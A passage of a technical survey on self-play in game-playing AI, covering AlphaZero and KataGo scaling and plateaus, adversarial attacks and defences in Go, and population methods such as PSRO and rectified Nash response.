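Self-play can produce very large gains before progress slows. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of self-play, compared with 3,739 for the earlier AlphaGo Lee. Under the Elo formula, AlphaGo Lee would be expected to win about one game in 4,100 against AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind (2017) put AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, at roughly 4,800.

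AlphaZero's chess run lasted nine hours and 44 million games. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, or 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained similar networks for a million steps and played saved versions against each other. The results below are from the later version's side:

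| Versions, in training steps | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The second doubling of training thus brought less than half the gain of the first.

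McGrath and colleagues also tested when human chess concepts appeared in the network by measuring how accurately a linear formula could predict them from its internal activity. The network learned roughly what each piece is worth between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. King safety and mobility began to affect its evaluations at about 32,000 steps, and it adopted standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000. For many concepts, the formula's accuracy stopped rising at around 128,000 steps.

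AlphaZero may have kept learning after that plateau. The researchers had cut the learning rate tenfold at 100,000 steps, which slows all further change, and they were looking only for concepts that people already had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not appear in human games, and kept only the new concepts that another AI system could be taught. These concepts are reusable structure in the sense described earlier, because a different learner could benefit from them.

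A system trained by self-play can also discard what it has learned. According to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), AlphaZero used common human corner sequences in Go for a period before abandoning them, presumably for better moves.

### Games small enough to play almost perfectly

Hex is the clearest example of a program running out of room to improve. Players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

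On every board, strength followed an S-shaped curve as training compute increased. It began near random play, rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, and then flattened. The best networks played as well as MoHex, so their curves flattened because they had reached perfect play.

Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If this trend continued far beyond the boards that Jones tested, perfect play on a 19×19 board would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. In large games, programs are therefore likely to level off for other reasons before they reach perfect play.

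*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found a similar ceiling in Connect Four. Its largest networks came within 10 Elo of a perfect solver, which corresponds to an expected score of about 48.6% against the solver.

Holding a perfect opponent level from the opening position is easier than finding the best move in every position. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared AlphaZero's moves with a solver's in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. They also trained a version whose loss included the solver's answers. These are the shares of moves in full games that matched the solver:

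| Game | Self-play only | With the solver's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% |

All 60 Connect Four games from self-play-only training contained at least one move that differed from the solver's choice. Some of these moves may still have been winning, since the solver ranks faster wins higher, but in a sample game the position's value repeatedly changed between winning, drawn and losing.

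On square Chomp boards, by contrast, self-play alone matched the solver on every winning turn in the sample games. Square boards, unlike rectangular ones, have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm.

Both versions used the same search budget, so the Chomp results show that the network could represent much better play than self-play had found. The training losses flattened but kept oscillating, which suggests that training had not reached a fixed point. Kong and colleagues tested only the final networks, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

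### When the network or the search is too small

A network can also stop improving because it is too small to learn more. Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes and found that each size approached its own limit. Below the level of perfect play, a network with twice the parameters had an expected score of about 65% against the smaller one. The best use of a fixed compute budget was to train a larger network and stop long before it levelled off.

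More search can make up for less training. In 9×9 Hex, Jones found that a program trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 15 times as much search during play to reach the same strength. A program that has levelled off can therefore often play better by searching for longer.

The longest public record of self-play in Go is KataGo's training run, which began in November 2020 and relies on volunteers' computers. 1,520 people have contributed 106 million training games. The run has produced 958 networks, and the newest is also the strongest of those with a reliable rating, so progress has not stopped after almost six years.

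But the developers kept changing the network. They moved to a larger one in January 2022, a new design in 2023, another larger one in 2024 and transformers in August 2026. In April 2026 they also began generating games with a network that other developers had trained partly on additional data. The run therefore cannot show whether the original network would still be improving if it trained only on its own games.

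Its ratings compare networks at equal amounts of search rather than equal computing time, which favours large, slow networks. The networks also play only one another, so the ratings can miss weaknesses they all share, including those that attacks on Go programs exploit.

### When games stop reaching instructive positions

Self-play mostly revisits a small number of common positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that a position's frequency in AlphaZero's games is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common position occurs about a thousandth as often as the most common one. In Connect Four, the networks predicted results less accurately in rarer positions, even though those positions were easier for a conventional solver to solve.

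Larger networks do not always fix this. In Oware and Checkers, many games converge on the same few endings, so some late positions are very common. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played these games worse. They predicted the common endings better but got worse at the early positions, which matter more.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, tested directly whether a program that had levelled off still had something to learn. They took a strong network for Go on a 9×9 board and continued training it in three ways. Ordinary AlphaZero always started games from the empty board. Another method, Go-Exploit, often started from earlier positions picked at random. Their own method often started from positions that the program had misjudged, as measured by

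$$R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i)-z\big)^2,$$

where $V(s_i)$ is the search's evaluation at step $i$, $z$ is the final result and $T$ is the last step. If a program rates its position at 0.8 for the rest of the game and then loses, this score is about 3.2.

A position can score high because the program evaluated it wrongly or because a later blunder reversed the result. The method therefore replays the position and averages the new score with the old one, so it stops using a position once the program handles it reliably. A small addition to the network also selects promising positions that the search considered but the game never reached.

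| Further training | Win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|
| None | 69.3% |
| AlphaZero | 70.2% |
| Go-Exploit | 69.2% |
| Restarts from misjudged positions | 78.2% |

The margins of error were about 2.6 percentage points, so neither AlphaZero nor Go-Exploit made a measurable difference. The successful method used the same search budget and almost the same network, without being given the correct moves. The original program had levelled off because its usual games rarely reached the positions it misjudged.

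Choosing old positions at random works better earlier in training, when a program still misjudges many of them. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) introduced Go-Exploit and found that it learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. Tsai and colleagues saw the same early advantage, but it faded as training went on, probably because the program had come to judge most of the stored positions correctly.

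Developers now use similar methods. In the chess system that *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes, half the games start with up to eight random moves. The other half normally start from stored positions where the search had found several plausible moves, and the program then plays one it has not yet tried. KataGo's *Extra Networks* includes a network from October 2023 that was fine-tuned on 9×9 positions, many of which the main networks had badly misjudged. It is probably still among the strongest KataGo networks on that board, even compared with newer ones.

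### Why backgammon keeps supplying new positions

TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself and eventually reached the level of the world's best players. At each turn, it compared its latest prediction of the game's result with its previous one. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* explains that the program used the difference to correct its earlier predictions, by amounts that shrank exponentially the further back they were.

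In *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair (1996) argued that TD-Gammon's learning rule was not the main reason for its success. They trained a network with about 4,000 parameters by a much simpler method, which they describe as hill-climbing in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. The champion starts with all its weights at zero and plays against slightly altered copies of itself. When a copy does better, the champion's weights shift towards the copy's. This method produced a competitive player, which they attributed to the way each player's improvement changes the challenge facing the other, and to the dynamics of backgammon.

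The dice make this account plausible. There are 21 different rolls of two dice, so even two players who always make the same choices soon reach unfamiliar positions. A weak player also wins some games by luck, so the results do not become completely one-sided. Because the rolls vary and every game has a winner, two players can't settle into repeating one safe game or drawing every game.

In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, however, Tesauro showed that the hill-climbing network played much worse against a standard opponent than TD-Gammon's 1992 networks did. He suggested that it had learned only a linear approximation to good play. Backgammon's dynamics may help explain why simple self-play avoids getting stuck early, but they do not mean that any learning rule would have reached TD-Gammon's level.

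### What draws in computer chess reveal

Chess involves no chance, and strong programs often draw. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Draws between successive versions of AlphaZero also became more common during training, rising from 22.2% to 58.4% in positional openings. Organisers of computer chess tournaments commonly make programs start from preset openings, often unbalanced ones, to get fewer draws and more varied games.

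Frequent draws between strong programs could reflect convergence on similar play, but they don't prove it, because a draw means only that neither side made a mistake large enough to lose. As Silver and colleagues note, experts believe that perfect chess is a draw, and a small advantage is often not enough to win. Two programs with very different styles would therefore draw more often if they made fewer serious mistakes. AlphaZero and Stockfish worked very differently, with AlphaZero examining 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million.

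Draw rates also depend on the game and the opening. AlphaZero drew only 2 of its 100 shogi games against Elmo, a champion program. Versions of AlphaZero from 64,000 and 128,000 training steps drew 58.4% of their games against each other from positional openings, but only 33.8% from tactical ones. These versions also came from the same training run, so any similarity between them is weak evidence about programs that learned separately.

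An untrained AlphaZero network gives White's 20 possible first moves in chess about equal probability, which is 4.32 bits of entropy. After a million training steps, entropy had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in the three runs that McGrath and colleagues compared, equivalent to choosing evenly among seven or eight moves. The noise added during training probably kept some weak moves in use.

Separate runs did not always narrow to the same choice. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%. The other two gave more than 85% to an older reply, a pawn move on the edge of the board. In theory, the two replies are about equally good. Such a difference can last under the AlphaZero update because the search does not systematically shift probability between moves of equal value. *Diversifying AI* (2023) deliberately uses differences between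 strong players by combining varied AlphaZero players into a team.

Frequent draws can also hide progress, because they compress the Elo scale. A player that wins 28% of its games and never loses scores 64%, which is a lead of only 100 Elo. A flat rating curve is therefore weaker evidence that learning has stopped in chess than in a game without draws.

If almost every self-play game ends in a draw, the results also carry less information for training. When wins, draws and losses are equally likely, a game's result carries 1.58 bits on average. If 98% of games are draws and the rest split evenly between wins and losses, the average falls to about 0.16 bits. Unbalanced openings can make results less predictable.

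Go programs can do the same by changing the komi, the points that White receives to compensate for moving second. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo trained on a famously hard Go problem by starting games from positions within it. The developers set the komi for each position to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, so that even small mistakes could decide the game. They did not give KataGo the moves human experts thought best.

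## Weaknesses that self-play leaves in Go programs

A Go program whose rating has stopped rising may still be far from equilibrium, because ratings may not reflect weaknesses that the rated programs share. Nobody can measure exploitability exactly in Go or Stratego, but a single opponent can set a lower bound. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the opponent plays each colour equally often and wins a share $w$ of its games, the program's exploitability is at least $2w-1$. An opponent that wins more than half the time therefore proves that the program has not reached equilibrium.

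### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent for KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They froze a KataGo network from 2022 and trained a second network, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker can do this without seeing the network's weights, as long as they can run the network on any position.

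An untrained network would lose almost every game against a strong program, so the adversary first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions and then to versions with more search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained a new adversary.

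The new adversary found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. An amateur in KataGo's place would capture the small group inside first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before it loses the ring.

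KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this cyclic attack while using 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human. If the adversary took each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.946, almost as bad as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. More search helped, but at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games to an adversary using only 600.

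Wang and colleagues put the adversary's training compute at 14% of KataGo's, which later work revised to 10%. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary, so Go is non-transitive even at KataGo's level.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional who received it almost certain to win. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other strong programs.

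### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

It is fairly easy to train a Go program against one known attack, but harder to make it withstand an adversary that trains against it afterwards. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against such adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developers had already adopted one of these defenses. In December 2022, they began starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. In February 2024, they added positions from two of the new attacks. One attack's win rate then fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits per move, and the other's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that beat the updated network.

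For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training a defender and training an attacker. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The next attacker trained against the improved defender.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so they combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that they had learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, and that this rule failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

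All three defences failed against new adversaries:

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
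| | | | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, final attacker | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| | | | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| | | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. This explains the very high figure for the vision transformer, which was itself trained for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). Adapting the original cyclic adversary to beat it took 409 GPU-days. Adapting that adversary to beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network.

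The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table almost stopped winning when the nine-round defender searched 4,096 positions, and so did another attacker that won 91% of games when the defender searched 512. But the nine-round defender became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the network it started from.

Ordinary self-play did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues tested saved versions of the vision transformer, and of a convolutional network trained for comparison, against two cyclic adversaries. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as they got stronger. A rising rating is therefore poor evidence that a program is approaching equilibrium.

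### Nine rounds of variations on one idea

The nine-round contest did not converge. Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The next attacker usually learned to win again, at least against a defender with little search. The contest also did not cycle back to old strategies. Defenders with at least 16 visits generally beat all earlier attackers, and attackers generally beat all earlier defenders. One reason defenders kept beating earlier attackers is that their training data included games from every previous round.

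Yet every attacker exploited a cyclic group. One built a very large group inside the ring, and several later attackers built a small group there. Two used groups involving ko, a situation in which the players could keep recapturing each other's stones if the rules allowed it. The last ended up using a small diamond of stones. Anyone who knows how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, because the defense is still to capture the inside group in time.

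How much novelty the contest produced depends on the observer, as in the definition of open-endedness given earlier. Each attack was new to the defender, which had to train again to defend against it. A human player who understood the first attack would have learned little from the other eight.

The number of possible variations may be very large. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a short summary of this research, KataGo's developer lists some of the features that can vary, such as the size of the ring, whether it encloses a safe space of its own, and how many empty points are next to each group. The number of combinations grows exponentially. An adversary also has little reason to look for more variations once it has found one that works.

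Starting each attacker from the previous one probably made the attacks more alike, but it cannot fully explain the similarity. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker against the final defender from a much earlier starting point, before the original adversary had discovered cyclic attacks. This attacker skipped the intermediate rounds and still learned a cyclic attack, although with an unusually complicated ring.

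The contest also gives little indication of whether the variations were running out. Training an attacker took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days per round, with no steady rise, but the researchers stopped different rounds for different reasons. Overall, attack took 5,114 GPU-days and defence took 282. The shortage of new attacks limited the number of rounds more than the defender's ability to learn from them did.

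### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a new kind of attack, the gift attack, by training against KataGo's December 2023 network from the same early starting point, which they had chosen to encourage exploration. In this attack, KataGo makes a needless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo apparently predicts that it can then take one back, but most versions of Go have a superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position and makes this recapture illegal. One of the adversary's groups that had seemed dead then survives, which is disastrous for KataGo.

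To defend against this attack, a player has to see that its order of moves brings the superko rule into play. Knowing how to escape a cyclic attack doesn't help, because there is no ring to defend. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so search corrects it fairly easily, and the attack's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could carry it out against KataGo with one visit per move but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512. In a cyclic attack, the danger can lie much further ahead. Pelrine used one to beat the same KataGo network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

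The two weaknesses also seem to have different origins. According to KataGo's developer, cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too few examples to learn from. Shapes like the one in the gift attack are fairly common in ordinary games, but they are harmless there because the stones were played in a different order. The network's predictions for the attack positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The developer's best guess is that the network has overgeneralized from the harmless cases.

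### False beliefs about positions that never arise

In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described self-confirming equilibrium, a concept in game theory that can leave players with mistakes they never discover. Each player does the best they can given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs must be correct for every situation that arises, but they can be wrong about situations that never do. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

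Suppose Ann can either accept a draw or attack. If she attacks, Bob can reply well and win, or reply badly and lose. Ann believes that Bob would reply well, so she always accepts the draw. He would in fact reply badly, but this never lowers his payoff because she never attacks. However often they play, neither sees anything that contradicts their beliefs. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, Ann could raise her payoff from 0 to 1 by attacking, so they are not at a Nash equilibrium and their exploitability is 1/2. The draw doesn't reveal this, since perfect play would also lead to a draw.

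Self-play can hide a mistake in the same way. KataGo plays both sides with the same network, so if the network wrongly rates rings as safe, neither side is likely to attack one. The games then include few such attacks and do little to correct the error. An outside adversary doesn't share the error and can expose it by attacking rings.

A stricter version of the concept requires players to predict correctly even in situations that an opponent could create by deviating from normal play, because learners may occasionally meet an erratic opponent and learn what happens then. Adding an adversary to KataGo's training has a similar effect, which fits the finding that defenders learned to beat the attackers they had met.

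But the concept fits KataGo only loosely. KataGo has not converged, since its networks are still improving, and nobody has shown that its moves are best responses to its beliefs. Ann is wrong about what Bob would do, whereas KataGo misjudges positions whose consequences follow from rules it already has. With enough computing power, it could correct the mistake by searching, without playing another game. Cyclic groups also do occur in self-play, though rarely. In the gift attack, the network appears to have learned something false about a rare position from common ones.

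Self-confirming equilibrium explains even less well why the defences failed. The theory allows players to hold a separate belief about each situation, and it does not describe how a lesson from one should carry over to another. KataGo has now trained on many cyclic positions, and the nine-round defender faced cyclic attacks in a substantial share of its training games. Both still misjudged new variations that an amateur would recognise at once. The theory helps explain how the weakness could survive self-play, but the weakness survived adversarial training because the programs failed to generalise.

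### Whether self-play is the cause

Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause of the cyclic weakness, because a program that meets only an identical opponent may have little reason to explore. Several strong Go programs have the weakness, and those with known designs use both convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style self-play. The vision transformer has no convolutional layers in the main part of its network but was also vulnerable, which left self-play as a candidate. The researchers acknowledge that the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally.

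Networks trained without self-play can also lose to the cyclic adversary, which suggests a cause broader than self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed one in 23.9%.

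So a network can have trouble with rings even if it has never played itself. If large rings are also rare in human games, the common factor may be a lack of examples rather than self-play. This evidence is limited because the test began with the dangerous position already on the board, and the networks were much weaker than the best versions of KataGo. A stronger test would compare two programs of similar strength, one trained by self-play and the other against a wide range of opponents.

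### Robustness in Go as of 2026

The mixed network's result is encouraging, but Ju and colleagues tested it only against an old adversary that could not adapt. The vision transformer did even better in that kind of test, losing 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 visits. It still lost 78% of its games to the adapted adversary, even when it searched 128 times as many positions.

KataGo itself switched to transformers in August 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, then reported "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its announcement *Transformers are here*, but gave no results against adversaries. Given what happened to the earlier vision transformer, the switch alone is not good evidence that KataGo can now resist a new cyclic attack.

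Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in July 2026, but this is not evidence of the old weakness either. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting in the middle game. Shin began that game with a lead of 18.5 points and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The result is evidence of KataGo's playing strength under those conditions, but not of how it would fare against an opponent trained to exploit it.

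Every trained adversary faced a frozen program, so it could repeat a winning trick indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead keep updating while an attacker searches for weaknesses. They also suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a defender could train against many more. Neither approach guarantees robustness, because the defender would still need to generalise to attacks it had not seen.

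## Training populations to keep strategies diverse

A program that trains only against its latest copy faces one style of play at a time. Researchers can vary its opponents by keeping old versions or by training a whole population of agents together. In non-transitive games, learning may never settle without this variety. In more transitive games, variety mainly helps a program handle unfamiliar situations, and it can make the program somewhat weaker.

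### How a learner forgets old opponents

A learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors still loses to moves it has abandoned, but its training games don't show this. Larger learners forget in the same way, and their ratings may barely reflect it.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured forgetting in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. In this video game, two players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. The researchers trained versions of the program that chose their opponents differently:

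| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copy, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against only the latest copy gave almost the highest rating, but at a typical point in training, the program won only 46% of games against one of its earlier versions. Playing all past versions equally often reduced forgetting but made the program much weaker, probably because it spent many games on opponents it already beat almost every time.

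### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses game theory to decide how much each old strategy should count. It starts with one or more strategies and repeats four steps:

1. Play every strategy in the population against every other and record the average results in a payoff table.
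2. Treat the table as a small game, in which a move means choosing a strategy from the population, and find its Nash equilibrium. This gives a mixture of the strategies.
3. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture. The "oracle" in the name is whatever procedure finds this best response, usually reinforcement learning.
4. Add the new strategy to the population.

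If the population contains only rock, the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. Once scissors is added, the equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time. No strategy can beat that, so the procedure ends. Ordinary self-play finds the same three moves in the same order but then cycles forever, because it always trains against the newest one.

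PSRO ends when no new best response improves on the strategies already in the population. If the best responses are exact, the final mixture is an equilibrium of the full game, and PSRO eventually reaches it because the number of pure strategies is finite. In a large game, though, reinforcement learning only approximates a best response. If it finds no improvement, the population may be at equilibrium, or training may have missed a better strategy.

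### Why the population may have to grow very large

Imagine rock-paper-scissors with 101 moves arranged in a circle, where each move beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. The only equilibrium plays all 101 moves equally often. If PSRO starts with one move, each round adds only the next move round the circle, so it needs all 101 before it can represent the equilibrium. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, make the same point with six moves. (Their example is less clear-cut, because with an even number of moves, playing every other move equally often is also an equilibrium.)

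The population's mixture can also become easier to exploit as PSRO adds strategies. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which move 2 beats move 1 by one point, move 3 beats move 2 by two points, and moves 1 and 3 tie. A population containing only move 1 has an exploitability of 1. After PSRO adds move 2, the equilibrium of the payoff table is to play move 2 every time, which has an exploitability of 2. The table doesn't show this increase because it doesn't yet include move 3.

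A safer mixture of the same two moves plays move 1 two thirds of the time, and its exploitability is only 2/3. Anytime double oracle, McAleer and colleagues' remedy, looks for such mixtures by letting the opponent use any strategy in the game, not just those in the population. Exploitability then never rises between rounds, because a larger population can still use any earlier mixture. But the method still needs all 101 moves in the circular game.

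Training takes fewer rounds if the population can also include strategies that choose moves at random. In the circular game, adding the strategy "choose uniformly among all 101 moves" would solve the game immediately. Finding the ideal strategy to add is as hard as solving the game, but even a rough approximation reduced exploitability much faster in small games such as Leduc, a simplified form of poker. This speed matters because researchers almost always stop PSRO early in large games.

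### Strength, style and rectified Nash response

Whether a learner needs a population depends on how much of the game is cyclic. Averaging separates the transitive and cyclic parts. Suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Averaging each player's results over all three players, counting 0 against itself, gives ratings of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. These ratings predict that A will beat B by 1, B will beat C by 1 and A will beat C by 2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each win is worth 3 points. A learner that keeps switching to whatever beats its last strategy goes from C to B to A and then back to C, the lowest-rated player.

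A population that covers the cycle can reach equilibrium, but Balduzzi and colleagues argue that this is not enough. In their disc game, each agent is a point on a disc, and the payoff of agent $v$ against agent $w$ is $v_1w_2-v_2w_1$. The agent at the centre ties with every other agent, which makes it an equilibrium. Three agents spaced evenly around the centre play rock-paper-scissors, with larger wins and losses the further out they are. An equal mixture of the three gets the same payoffs as the agent at the centre, even if all three are close to the centre. PSRO therefore stops, because no new agent can beat the mixture, even though agents further out would win by much more against an opponent who always plays rock.

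Here, convergence and diversity pull in different directions. More varied agents can't make the population less exploitable, because its exploitability is already zero, but they can win more against imperfect opponents. To keep the population growing, Balduzzi and colleagues reward what they call effective diversity:

$$d=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\max(A_{ij},0),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s payoff against agent $j$ and $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the equilibrium mixture. For three rock-paper-scissors agents that win by 0.1, $d$ is about 0.03, and if they win by 1 it is about 0.33. If one agent beats all the others, $d$ is zero, so losing in unusual ways earns nothing.

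The resulting method, rectified Nash response, trains each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against the agents that it beats or ties with. In the disc game this pushes the agents outwards, whereas training them against the agents they lose to pulls them inwards. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide coins among several areas and try to win the most areas, and on a related game with continuous strategies. In both games, the method produced stronger populations than PSRO. Self-play did worst when only its final agent counted, but it slightly outperformed PSRO in Blotto when the researchers kept all its past agents, so part of the benefit came from keeping old strategies.

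Ignoring weaknesses can keep a population from finding the best strategy. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat each of the others by 0.4, that move would be the best way to play, and PSRO would find it immediately. Under rectified Nash response, though, the rock agent trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors, where staying with rock earns 0.5 on average and the new move earns 0.4. The paper and scissors agents also do better by keeping their own moves, so the population never finds the new one. Balduzzi and colleagues describe another failure, in which the method fills the population with specialists that each exploit one opponent.

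### The spinning top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy share a shape. If height represents playing strength and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, the game looks like a spinning top. There are few ways to play terribly or extremely well, and a huge variety of mediocre styles that counter one another. If this is right, a learner needs the most varied opponents at middling strength and less variety as it improves further.

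They prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Suppose each player can convey $n$ bits through its moves while either side can still win. One can then build about $2^n$ strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Each strategy opens with moves that spell out its number, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a prearranged table. In Go, each player can convey at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern among 47 strategies.

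No one would play such strategies, and their existence doesn't show how narrow the game is near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments to show that. They generated about 1,000 players for each of several small games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, by varying how far a search program looked ahead and the random choices it made. Some players were designed to lose. The researchers found the equilibrium mixture of all the players, set aside the players in it as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. The clusters were largest among players of middling strength and small among the strongest and weakest, as the hypothesis predicts. Blotto did not fit the hypothesis, because its clusters kept growing as play improved.

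The clusters also help explain how large a population needs to be. A cluster's equilibrium mixture at least ties with every strategy in that cluster and every weaker one, so a new strategy that beats every member of the cluster must belong to a stronger cluster. If the population omits some members, a new strategy can beat every opponent in it without being stronger overall. In simulated training on these games, small populations cycled, but above a critical size almost all runs reached the best available strategies. A single opponent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population size stopped the cycling in the disc game.

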